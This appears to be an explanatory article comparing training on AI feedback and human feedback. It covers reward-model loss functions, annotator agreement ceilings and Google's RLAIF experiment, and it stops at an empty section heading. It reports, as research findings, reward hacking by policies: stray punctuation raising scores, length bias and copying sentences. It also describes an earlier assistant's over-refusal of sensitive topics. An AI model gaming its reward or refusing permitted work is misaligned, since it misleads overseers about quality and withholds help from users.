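# Must AI Feedback Match Human Preferences to Train a Good Reward Model?

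## How a reward model is trained on an AI's preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The language model in training, called the policy, then learns to write answers that score highly. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have another language model, an AI labeler, make the comparisons instead. This variant is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The Google study *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

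With the best prompts that Lee and colleagues found, the AI labeler picked the same answer as people on 78% of pairs of summaries, 69% of pairs of helpful replies and 72% of pairs of harmless replies. A reward model trained on these labels therefore learns from many that people would reject. How much this matters depends on how the labels shape the reward model and how the reward model then shapes the policy.

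### From two summaries to one label

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first date, a trip to the beach. One model's summary (A) mentions that he met the girl a few days ago and includes his question about what to bring and do. Another model's summary (B) leaves out how they met, but mentions that they are cycling there and that he is nervous and excited. Reasonable people could disagree about which is better. On this kind of task, the OpenAI researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons, and their hired labelers agreed with the researchers on 77%.

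The two answers in a pair usually come from the policy before reinforcement learning, or from closely related models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) sampled both answers from the model they were about to train. They suspected this would help because the reward model would then learn from text similar to what the policy generates, at least early in training.

Lee and colleagues then prompted the AI labeler with an instruction, optional worked examples, the post with its two numbered summaries, and a closing string such as "Preferred Response=". A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The researchers took the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" and rescaled them to sum to one.

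Suppose the labeler gives summary A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first. The researchers then swap the order and ask again, because language models tend to favour a position. This time A gets 0.5. The final label is the average, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The largest labeler in the Google study, from the PaLM 2 family of models, picked the same position both times, regardless of which summary was there, in 18% of pairs. The smallest did so in 56%.

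A label of 0.6 to 0.4 is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that A won. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones. They suspected this was because the labeler's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated 60% likely to be better were better about 60% of the time. But when the labeler writes out its reasoning first, it usually ends by naming a winner, which pushes the probability close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues therefore forced these probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%, and found that this improved the policy's behaviour.

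### From labels to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. In the standard design, described in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026), the model takes the post and one summary as input, and the final layer turns its internal representation at the last token into a single number. This number is $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $x$ is the post, $y$ is the summary and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights.

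Labels concern pairs, while scores belong to single summaries. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, connects the two. It sets the probability that A beats B to

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_A) - r_\theta(x, y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged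 zero.

Training adjusts $\theta$ to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For hard labels the loss on one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen summary and $y_r$ the rejected one. For a soft label, let $p$ be the labeler's probability for A and let $\Delta = r_\theta(x, y_A) - r_\theta(x, y_B)$ be A's lead. The loss then becomes a weighted sum of the two possible verdicts:

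$$L = -\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Under a hard label for A, the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, so training on this pair alone would push the scores apart without limit. Under the label of 0.6 to 0.4, the loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.6$, which is a lead of about 0.41 points. The loss is higher at a lead of two points (0.93) than at no lead (0.69). An uncertain label therefore trains the model toward a small difference in score, which also limits the damage if the labeler was wrong about A and B.

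The label on A and B is also only one of many. Google trained its reward models for summaries on a dataset of about 92,000 comparisons, and each model had to fit them all with a single set of weights. The model can learn which features the preferred summaries tend to have across the whole dataset. Lee and colleagues describe the process as a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's behaviour to another.

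### From the score to a trained policy

The reinforcement learning stage no longer uses the AI labeler. The policy reads a post and writes a summary, and the reward model scores the summary. The training algorithm makes summaries that score above expectation more likely and the others less likely, and this process repeats over many posts. Xiao and Zhu note that the reward model learned from pairs of summaries but now scores each summary alone.

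The policy does not train on the raw score. Stiennon and colleagues used the reward

$$R(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy now writes summary $y$ for post $x$, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is that probability before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If B scores 1.5, the policy is now 55 times as likely to write it as at the start, and $\beta$ is 0.05, then the logarithm is about 4, the penalty is 0.2, and the reward is 1.3.

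Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and to keep its summaries close to the kind the reward model learned from, where the model's scores are most trustworthy. Even with a penalty, Lee and colleagues' policies started ending summaries with stray full stops and spaces, possibly because these raised the score. The researchers removed these characters before showing the summaries to human evaluators.

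A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This requires generating N times as many answers for every question. Researchers like the method as a quick test of a scoring rule. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. As N grew, summaries picked by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those picked by the reward models. A developer can also train the policy on the winning answers, a method that Lambert treats separately as rejection sampling.

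### Agreement, accuracy and the quality of the policy

Two percentages turn up constantly in work on AI feedback, and they are easy to confuse. The first is agreement, the share of answer pairs on which a labeler picks the answer that humans picked:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbf{1}\big(\arg\max_j \, p_{ij} = h_i\big)$$

$D$ is the number of pairs, $p_{ij}$ is the labeler's probability that answer $j$ of pair $i$ is better, and $h_i$ is the answer the human picked. $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the human chose A, labels of 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.99 to 0.01 in favor of A both count as full matches.

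The second is accuracy, the share of pairs that a trained reward model ranks in the reference order, which is usually the order humans gave:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{w}) > r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{l})\big)$$

Here $M$ is the number of pairs held back from training, and $y_i^{w}$ and $y_i^{l}$ are the answers that humans preferred and rejected in pair $i$. A pair counts the same whether the preferred answer scores higher by 0.01 points or by 5, although how widely the scores differ also affects how well the policy learns.

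Researchers can compute agreement before training a reward model, and accuracy before training a policy on its reward. To find out whether the policy improved, they have to ask people. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which evaluators prefer one policy's answer to another's. The three measures can give conflicting results, as a small experiment by Lee and colleagues shows. They labelled the same task with two prompts, trained a reward model on each set of labels, and trained a policy on each reward model.

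| Prompt for the AI labeler | Agreement | Reward model's accuracy | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 76.1% | 77.9% | Lower win rate |
| Detailed instruction, with written reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | Higher win rate |

Choosing a reward model by its accuracy would have meant choosing the wrong one. The better policy did come from the labels with higher agreement, but this is a single comparison of two policies, and Lee and colleagues call for more rigorous experiments before drawing a firm conclusion. The two percentages in each row also come from different sets of pairs, so the 77.9% does not prove that a reward model was more accurate than its own labels. The agreement figures come from pairs on which the human annotators were highly confident, which probably favors the AI labeler when Lee and colleagues compare its 78% with the 73% to 77% at which humans agree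 with each other.

Both measures also depend on where the answers come from. ROUGE agreed with human labelers on about 57% of pairs when the summaries came from the OpenAI team's supervised models, which were trained only to imitate human-written summaries. On pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, the level expected by chance, while the reward models reached 62%. A policy in training keeps producing new kinds of answers, so a percentage measured on a fixed set of old ones is a weak guide to how well the reward model will rank the new ones.

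### The origin of AI feedback and its present use

AI feedback began with *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published in December 2022. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that was harmless without being evasive. Their earlier assistant had often refused to discuss sensitive subjects because human labelers had rewarded refusals. They wrote 16 short principles, drew one at random for each comparison, and asked a language model which of two answers fit the principle better. This produced 182,831 AI-labeled comparisons for harmlessness. They combined these with 135,296 human-labeled comparisons for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both sets. Human evaluators judged the resulting policy more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities.

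The method has since become a default part of training, according to the November 2026 version of Lambert's textbook. Lambert reports that Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models, with updated principles, and that NVIDIA trains on a mix of human preferences and AI feedback. OpenAI has taken a related approach, training reasoning models such as o1 to refer to written policies on behaviour.

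Developers do not always use AI labels to train a reward model. Direct preference optimization, which Xiao and Zhu describe, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. A developer can also use a language model's verdict as the reward, which makes the model an AI judge rather than a labeler. Lee and colleagues tried this by asking a model to rate each answer from 1 to 10 and averaging the ten possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. One advantage is that the judge does not depend on a fixed set of the policy's early answers, whereas a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy drifts away from the answers the reward model was trained on.

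Lambert writes that AI judges became more common from late 2024 as rubrics spread. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge uses to grade each answer, and a language model usually writes a separate one for each prompt. If a prompt asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, the first criterion might be that the answer names exactly five. Training on rubrics has improved scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

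Human labels are still used. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first, but expects larger operations to add human data eventually, and notes that companies see it as a major competitive advantage. Some researchers send the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to an AI labeler. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias, and that this bias can affect the policy in unintended ways that are hard to spot.

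## What the claim says and what it assumes

The case for training on AI labels rests on the claim that the labels need not agree perfectly with human preferences, provided they capture enough of the differences in quality to steer the policy. The claim is almost trivially true if read loosely, but a strict reading concerns how much agreement is enough, which few experiments have tested. Which reading applies depends on what an "effective" reward model has to achieve and whose preferences the labels should match.

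### What counts as effective

A reward model is effective if it trains a good policy, and researchers judge a policy by comparing it with another. The lowest standard is the model the policy started from. In the Google study by Lee and colleagues, evaluators preferred the summaries of the policy trained on AI labels to those of the starting model 71% of the time. A policy trained on human labels is a higher standard. The study also trained one on the same task, and evaluators preferred the two policies equally often. The highest standard is the best policy that any labels could have produced, which researchers can rarely identify.

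Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, could estimate it for one task, because they replaced people with a program. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored how positive a text sounded, and its scores stood in for human preferences. Researchers who know the true reward $r$ can write down the best policy for a given penalty strength $\beta$:

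$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the answer's true reward. Policies trained with a reward model fitted to 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons did almost as well as policies trained with the true reward. Policies still fell clearly short of the estimated optimum after two million practice texts, but longer training closed most of the gap. So a policy can miss the best attainable result for reasons unrelated to its labels.

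The same labels can pass one of these tests and fail another. *RLTHF* (2025) reports an experiment that trained policies on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The AI labels came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a third set of policies learned from AI labels that people had corrected at selected points. The figures are win rates against the starting model.

| Labels | Assistant dialogue | Reddit summaries |
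|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| AI, with selected human corrections | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The AI labels did not improve on the starting point for dialogue, but they did for summaries, where they came within a point of the human labels. The corrected labels did better than both, so matching the human labels was not the best result available.

Human labels can also be a poor standard. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts, and their hired labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases. The policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the post. The labelers liked copying so much that they preferred the first three sentences of the post to the policy's summary, by 55% to 45%. The researchers suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. An AI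 labeler that agreed perfectly with these people would have trained another policy that copies.

### Perfect agreement and enough agreement

Perfect agreement is not necessary, because policies have improved without it. Google's human-feedback policy was trained on labels from OpenAI's comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that two labelers agree on those comparisons only 72% of the time, yet the policy beat its starting model 73% of the time. The smallest AI labeler that Lee and colleagues tried agreed with people on just 62.7% of summary pairs, and a policy trained on its labels still beat the starting model 68% of the time.

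Neither result shows that 62.7% or 72% agreement is enough in general. To show that, a study would need to train policies on labels at many levels of agreement, keep the answers and training method the same, and have humans evaluate the policy at each level. Lee and colleagues compare only two levels at a time, and their comparisons suggest different trends.

| Agreement of the labels | Win rate of the policy against its starting model |
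|---|---|
| 62.7% and 78.0% | 68% and 71% |
| 76.1% and 78.0% | 63% and 67% |

In the top row, a gap of 15 points in agreement made no statistically significant difference. In the bottom row, where only the prompt differed, a gap of two points came with a larger difference in win rate. Evaluators comparing the two policies' summaries side by side preferred the one from the policy with higher agreement 59% of the time. Some of this could be chance, but the agreement percentage could also leave out something important about the labels.

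*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measures how reward models change as the share of randomly swapped labels rises from 0% to 50%. But a threshold found this way has been shown only for random swaps. Two labelers could agree with people equally often, each being wrong on a quarter of the pairs, even if one errs at random and the other errs whenever the worse answer is longer. There is no reason to expect their labels to produce identical policies.

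### Agreement with whom

Perfect agreement with "human preferences" would be easy to define if people agreed with each other. Suppose that half of the pairs in a dataset split people 90 to 10 and the other half split them 60 to 40. An imaginary labeler always picks the answer that most people prefer, so it never makes a mistake about the majority. If a share $q$ of people prefer answer A, then

$$P(\text{two people agree}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad P(\text{labeler agrees with one person}) = \max(q,\, 1-q)$$

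The majority vote of a small panel is a third possible target, because the majority among three people chosen at random sometimes differs from the preference of the wider population.

| Pairs | Two people agree | Flawless labeler and one person | Flawless labeler and a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 90 to 10 | 82% | 90% | 97% |
| Split 60 to 40 | 52% | 60% | 65% |
| All pairs | 67% | 75% | 81% |

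The flawless labeler disagrees with a randomly chosen person on a quarter of the pairs. No labeler could do better without knowing which person it will be compared with. Therefore, 75% agreement does not mean that 25% of the labels are mistakes.

A high agreement rate can also be misleading. Researchers often compare an AI labeler's agreement with people to the rate at which people agree with each other, and treat a higher figure as success. In this example, a labeler that picks the majority answer on the clear half of the pairs and flips a coin on the close half agrees with a random person 70% of the time. That is higher than the human rate of 67%, even though the labeler goes against the majority on a quarter of all pairs. If the same number of mistakes fell on the clear pairs instead, agreement would drop to 55%.

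With real data, researchers seldom know how each pair splits people, because most datasets contain one or a few judgments per pair. They can still put limits on the ceiling, meaning the highest possible agreement with one random person. Let $d$ be the distance between $q$ and one half. Two people agree with probability $\tfrac12 + 2d^2$, and the flawless labeler agrees with one person with probability $\tfrac12 + d$. If $A$ is the average agreement between two people, it follows that

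$$A \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{2A - 1}$$

The ceiling equals $A$ if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and it reaches the upper limit if all pairs are equally contested. For OpenAI's summaries, where labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, the ceiling is between 72% and 83%. Google's AI labeler scored 78%, which is within that range, but it was measured on high-confidence pairs, which probably have a higher ceiling.

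Published ceilings tend to be optimistic. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning with three possible verdicts, reports that annotators agreed with each other 71.7% of the time and gives a ceiling of 83.9%. Its formula assumes that every item is equally hard, which produces the highest ceiling the data allow. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), five professional designers compared AI-generated graphics. All five agreed on 17% of pairs, 36% split four to one, and 47% split three to two. Always siding with the majority would match one of these designers 74% of the time, which is the ceiling *TASTE* reports. But with only five designers, which graphic wins the majority is partly luck. The same splits imply that two designers agree on only about 57% of pairs, so the *TripScore* formula puts the ceiling for a sixth designer at 69% or less.

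### How much people disagree in practice

UltraFeedback, probably the most widely used public set of AI feedback, contains GPT-4's ratings of about 256,000 answers. *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-4's judgments with those of three students, who marked each of 400 pairs of answers, 100 from each of four test sets, as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. The students agreed with each other on 55% to 58% of pairs.

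Newer studies cover other kinds of work. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had industry professionals compare finished work, such as documents and slide decks, spending over an hour on each comparison. They then trained an automated grader to imitate the professionals. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) includes a test of which of two arguments is more persuasive, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) includes one on replies to people with dementia.

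| Study | Judgment | Two people | AI and one person | AI and a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four texts | about 60% | | |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | 73% to 77% | | |
| Cui and colleagues | Better answer, or a tie | 55% to 58% | 59.7% | 68.6% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Better piece of work | 71% | 66% | |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | More persuasive argument | 56% | | 72% |
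| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Better reply, three options | moderate | | 81.3% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing succeeds 25% of the time with four texts, 33% with three verdicts and 50% with two summaries. A rough correction subtracts the chance rate and divides the result by 100% minus that rate. After this correction, the researchers in the 2019 study agreed with each other about as well as OpenAI's researchers did a year later, with 60% becoming 0.47 and 73% becoming 0.46. The hired labelers in 2019 did much worse, matching the researchers only about 40% of the time before correction. Agreement between the students who judged GPT-4's feedback is about 0.34 after correction, compared with 0.40 between GPT-4 and a single student.

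The last column also needs care. *STATe-of-Thoughts* compares the AI judge's 72% agreement with the majority to the 56% agreement between individual people, but a majority is easier to match than one person. Cui and colleagues take GPT-4's rise from 59.7% agreement with individuals to 68.6% with the majority as a sign that it reflects collective preferences better than individual ones. Any competent labeler should show some rise, and the flawless one in the example gained six points in the same way. Stronger evidence for their view is that individual students agreed with majority votes only 60% to 63% of the time.

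Even the same person doesn't always prefer the same answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) showed people pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions, and ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later. They picked the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They did so 74% of the time when they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

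### Disagreement that is error and disagreement that is taste

Annotators disagree for different reasons, which call for different remedies. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which comes from problems such as lapses of attention and unclear instructions, from signal, which comes from differences in people's beliefs and experiences. Collecting more labels per pair would reduce the noise but would only measure the signal more precisely.

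Both are common. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest comparisons and about 65% of the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same trained policy. After discussing comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. This suggests that much of their disagreement came from details someone had missed, although discussion can also make people give in. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which is expected if some of the labelers' errors were independent. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), new human labels matched the original ones on 81% of the pairs that the researchers considered objective and 76% of the subjective ones. When people used AI tools and retrieved examples, their labels matched on 93% and 84%, so some of the mismatch on the objective pairs was avoidable.

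*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators' disagreements came more from taste than from error. Annotators preferred opposite answers on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, not counting cases with only slight preferences. In one example, the question was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer weighed several factors in 356 words, while the other called it a matter of personal preference in 53. Length played a part in about 40% of the disagreements the researchers examined, while factual or other errors played a part in 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other.

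But differences in taste don't explain every disagreement between an AI and people. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 and the students disagreed on reasoning tasks, including mathematics and coding. They asked another expert to work out the correct answers, and the results closely matched the students' verdicts, so GPT-4 was less reliable on those questions.

"Perfect" agreement could therefore mean several things. A labeler cannot agree perfectly with every individual. It could match the majority, or it could match the split, giving soft labels of 0.9 and 0.6 in the example above. Matching the split is more useful for a reward model because it shows which preferences are strong, but it does not raise the score on the usual measure of agreement. A developer may also want a standard that most labelers do not share, as Ziegler and colleagues did when their labelers rewarded copying. To estimate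 any of these targets well, researchers need many judgments of the same answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset with 2,582 prompts that were each annotated by at least ten people, but most comparisons used for training have far fewer annotators.

### The argument in four premises

From here on, a mistake is a label that goes against the preference of most people, unless the developer has set another standard. The argument that imperfect labels can train a good policy then needs four premises:

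1. The reward model averages out scattered mistakes.
2. The mistakes that remain do not form a pattern that the policy can learn.
3. The labels are right about the differences among answers that the policy actually gives.
4. Training stops before the remaining mistakes dominate.

If all four assumptions hold, a policy that raises its score also writes better answers. Any of them can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test.

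Averaging would let a reward model become more accurate than its labels, because unrelated mistakes pull its weights in different directions and tend to cancel. To test this premise, a researcher could take pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, reverse a quarter of the labels at random, and train a reward model on them. If the model then ranked only about 75% of new, clean pairs correctly, it would have gained nothing from averaging, and the premise would be false for that setting. The premise could also hold for common kinds of question but fail for rare ones, where the model sees too few labels for the mistakes to cancel.

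Averaging cannot remove what the mistakes have in common. If a labeler picks the longer answer whenever it is unsure, the reward model can learn to reward length, and the policy can learn to write longer answers. Some consistent mistakes don't have this effect. When the order of the summaries decided the verdict of Google's largest labeler, it chose the one shown first 94% of the time. But the reward model isn't given the order, so if the order is random, these mistakes act like random noise in its training data. The premise would be false if some feature predicted the labeler's mistakes and became more common in the policy's answers during training without people liking those answers better. Response style may be such a feature, since the disagreements between a real AI labeler and people in *ABC-Align* (2026) were concentrated there. Adding more AI labelers may not help. In *TaP* (2025),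 AI labelers agreed with each other more than 90% of the time but with people only around 80% of the time, which would be surprising if their mistakes were independent.

The premise about the policy's own answers matters because agreement is an average over whatever pairs the researchers collected. Suppose a labeler is right on 95% of pairs in which one answer is garbled and on 55% of pairs in which both are competent. With equal numbers of each, it is right 75% of the time, but once the policy stops writing garbled answers, its accuracy on the policy's pairs falls to 55%. A researcher could refute the premise by sampling pairs from the policy during training and finding that the labels, or the reward model trained on them, do little better than chance. People would have to agree with each other on those pairs, because where they are evenly split there is no majority preference for the labels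 to match.

The last premise is that developers stop training the policy before people's ratings of its answers begin to fall. A reward model can be right about most answers and still give a few bad ones very high scores, and a policy that trains for long enough may learn to produce them. Researchers could refute the premise by having people rate the policy at several points in training and showing that the ratings began to fall before the developer's rule said to stop. That rule usually needs information from outside the reward model. Lee and colleagues picked four high-scoring versions of each policy, used a separate language model to compare their answers with the starting model's, and read a dozen examples themselves before choosing one. Stopping in time also doesn't guarantee that AI feedback is "effective" in every sense. If people's ratings peak when the policy has barely improved,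 a developer who stops then can still have a worse policy than human labels would have trained.

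## Training on AI labels compared with training on human labels

The most direct test of the claim is still the 2024 Google study by Lee and colleagues. They took answer pairs that people had already labeled, had an AI labeler judge the same pairs, and trained one policy on each set of labels. Human evaluators then judged which policy was better. Later comparisons have used stronger labelers, but they tend to replace the human evaluators with another model or to train only a reward model and no policy.

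### The Google experiment

The study covered summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. The human labels came from OpenAI for the summaries and from Anthropic for the replies. Anthropic's two datasets each had more than 40,000 training comparisons. All the models were from Google's PaLM 2 family. The AI labeler was the large version, and the policies and reward models started from the extra-small one.

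Three human evaluators judged the answers to each of about 2,000 prompts. They ranked summaries and replies in the helpfulness task from best to worst. In the harmlessness task, they marked each reply as harmful or harmless because many replies were equally safe. The policy results below are win rates against the starting model for the first two tasks and the share of replies marked harmless for the third.

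| | Summaries | Helpful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of the AI labels | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model, AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy of the reward model, human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| Policy, AI labels | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| Policy, human labels | 73% | 64% | 76% |

Evaluators comparing answers side by side preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Neither result showed a statistically significant difference. The policy trained on AI labels was clearly better on harmlessness, where the starting model scored only 64%.

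The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels on all three tasks. The gap was widest for helpful replies, at eight points, yet the policies for that task were one point apart. Part of the accuracy gap probably arose because the test labels came from the same pool of annotators as the human training labels, so a reward model trained on those labels could gain accuracy by learning the annotators' habits. A different group of people judged the policies, and they had no particular reason to share those habits.

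Evaluators judged only whether a reply was harmful, so a policy that refused every request could have scored close to 100% on harmlessness. Bai and colleagues had tried to avoid training this kind of evasive assistant, and the 88% doesn't show whether Google's policy was evasive.

Length also complicates the results, because evaluators can mistake it for quality. Summaries from the two trained policies averaged just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the evaluators' choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal length.

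| Comparison | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels against starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels against starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful replies: AI labels against starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful replies: human labels against starting model | 64% | 61% |

After the correction for length, training on AI labels still ties with training on human labels, but the improvement in the summaries shrinks from 21 points above an even split to 9. The correction is rough and may also remove some real quality, since longer summaries can be better by including more of the post.

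Lee and colleagues also read the summaries. In one post, a teenager has bought a used gaming computer for 5,000 kroner and a monitor for about 2,000, and an angry mother wants the computer returned. The policy trained on human labels gave both prices correctly. The one trained on AI labels gave the computer's price as 7,000, but included more about the dispute, such as the shared family card used to pay for part of the monitor. In other cases, the policy trained on human labels invented details, and the one trained on AI labels wrote run-on sentences. In a blind comparison of 70 examples, the two policies' summaries did not differ significantly in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

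Two policies can tie even when the labels used to train them are not equally good. On a fourth dataset, of preferences collected from online forums, neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement once the researchers had corrected for length. On the other tasks, the extra-small policy may have been unable to benefit from labels better than the AI ones. Google's result is therefore stronger evidence that AI labels were good enough for these policies than that AI and human labels are equally informative.

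The AI labels also depended on human ones. Lee and colleagues chose the best prompt for each task by checking the AI labeler against 3,000 to 4,000 human-labeled pairs, and some techniques that seemed sensible reduced its agreement with the human labels. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed summary prompt reduced agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Sampling 16 written explanations and averaging the resulting verdicts reduced it from 78.0% to as little as 72.8%. A developer with no human labels would not have known to avoid these techniques. However, checking takes far fewer human labels than training does. AI labels are also cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated that labeling a pair of summaries costs $0.06 with an AI and $0.67 with a person.

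### A much weaker labeler

A labeler's agreement with human preferences does not appear to determine the quality of the policy. The extra-small PaLM 2 model had only 62.7% agreement with human preferences on summaries, but the policy trained on its labels beat the starting model almost as often as the policy trained on the large model's labels (68% against 71%). After correcting for length, both figures are 59%. The reward model trained on the extra-small model's labels reached an accuracy of 66.4%.

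Lee and colleagues averaged the labeler's verdicts over both orders, which may explain part of this. For 56% of pairs, the extra-small labeler picked the same position both times, almost always the second, so it favored a different response each time. Averaging these verdicts tends to give a label near 50 to 50, which has little influence on the reward model but still counts fully as a choice of one response in the agreement figure. A labeler with 62.7% agreement could therefore be fairly reliable on the pairs whose labels have more influence on the reward model, although the study does not report agreement separately for those pairs.

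The labels were 62.7% accurate, and the reward model trained on them was 66.4% accurate. A reward model can become more accurate than its labels when scattered mistakes average out, but these two figures come from different sets of pairs. The labels probably had the easier test, because it contained only high-confidence pairs, which would make the rise more impressive. With the large labeler, however, the reward model scored 3.8 points lower than the labels. On the two dialogue tasks, where neither test was limited to high-confidence pairs, it scored 1.3 and 2.4 points lower. These figures can't show how much averaging helped.

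### Better labels and a less accurate reward model

In the same study, when only the labeler's prompt changed, the labels that agreed more with human preferences trained a better policy, even though they produced a less accurate reward model. This is evidence for improving the labels, but against using the reward model's accuracy to judge whether the improvement worked.

But neither lesson is secure. Lee and colleagues' significance test shows that evaluators preferred one of these two policies to the other, but not that a second pair trained the same way would come out in the same order. In the same study, a policy trained on labels from the better prompt beat the starting model 71% of the time in the main experiment and 67% in this one. That four-point difference is as large as the one between the two prompts, which scored 63% and 67%. Correcting for length also reduces the preference in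 the direct comparison from 59% to 55%.

Even if the order of the two policies is reliable, the difference in agreement may not have caused it. The better prompt gave detailed criteria and asked the labeler to write out its reasoning, which could have changed how confident the labels were and which pairs the labeler got wrong. The 1.9-point difference in agreement is a small part of the difference between the two sets of labels. This might also be why the 15-point difference between the large and extra-small labelers appeared to matter less.

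### Rewards directly from an AI judge

In their experiment with direct rewards, Lee and colleagues used the extra-small PaLM 2 model as the AI judge. The experiment didn't use a reward model, so its results are only indirect evidence of how well AI labels train one.

On summaries, evaluators preferred the policy trained this way to the starting model 74% of the time. They preferred it 60% of the time to the policy whose reward model had learned from the same extra-small model's labels. Correcting for length reduces these figures to 65% and 56%. On helpful replies, the policy beat the starting model 66% of the time, even though the starting model was also the judge, so a model was able to improve using its own ratings.

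A policy trained with rewards from a model that looked like a poor labeler, with 62.7% agreement, matched any policy in the main comparison. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because a separate reward model loses some information when it learns from the labels, and becomes outdated as the policy changes. The format may also have helped, because a judge that rates one answer at a time cannot favor the first or second position, which was the extra-small model's main weakness when it compared pairs.

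Outdated reward models are a problem for human labels too. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that reward models trained on human preferences generalise poorly to unfamiliar inputs. Strong AI judges that reason before answering generalise better, even without extra training, but cost much more to run. The advantage of direct rewards may therefore come from judging each new answer, whether humans or an AI supplied the original labels.

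### Labels from a model with 125 million parameters

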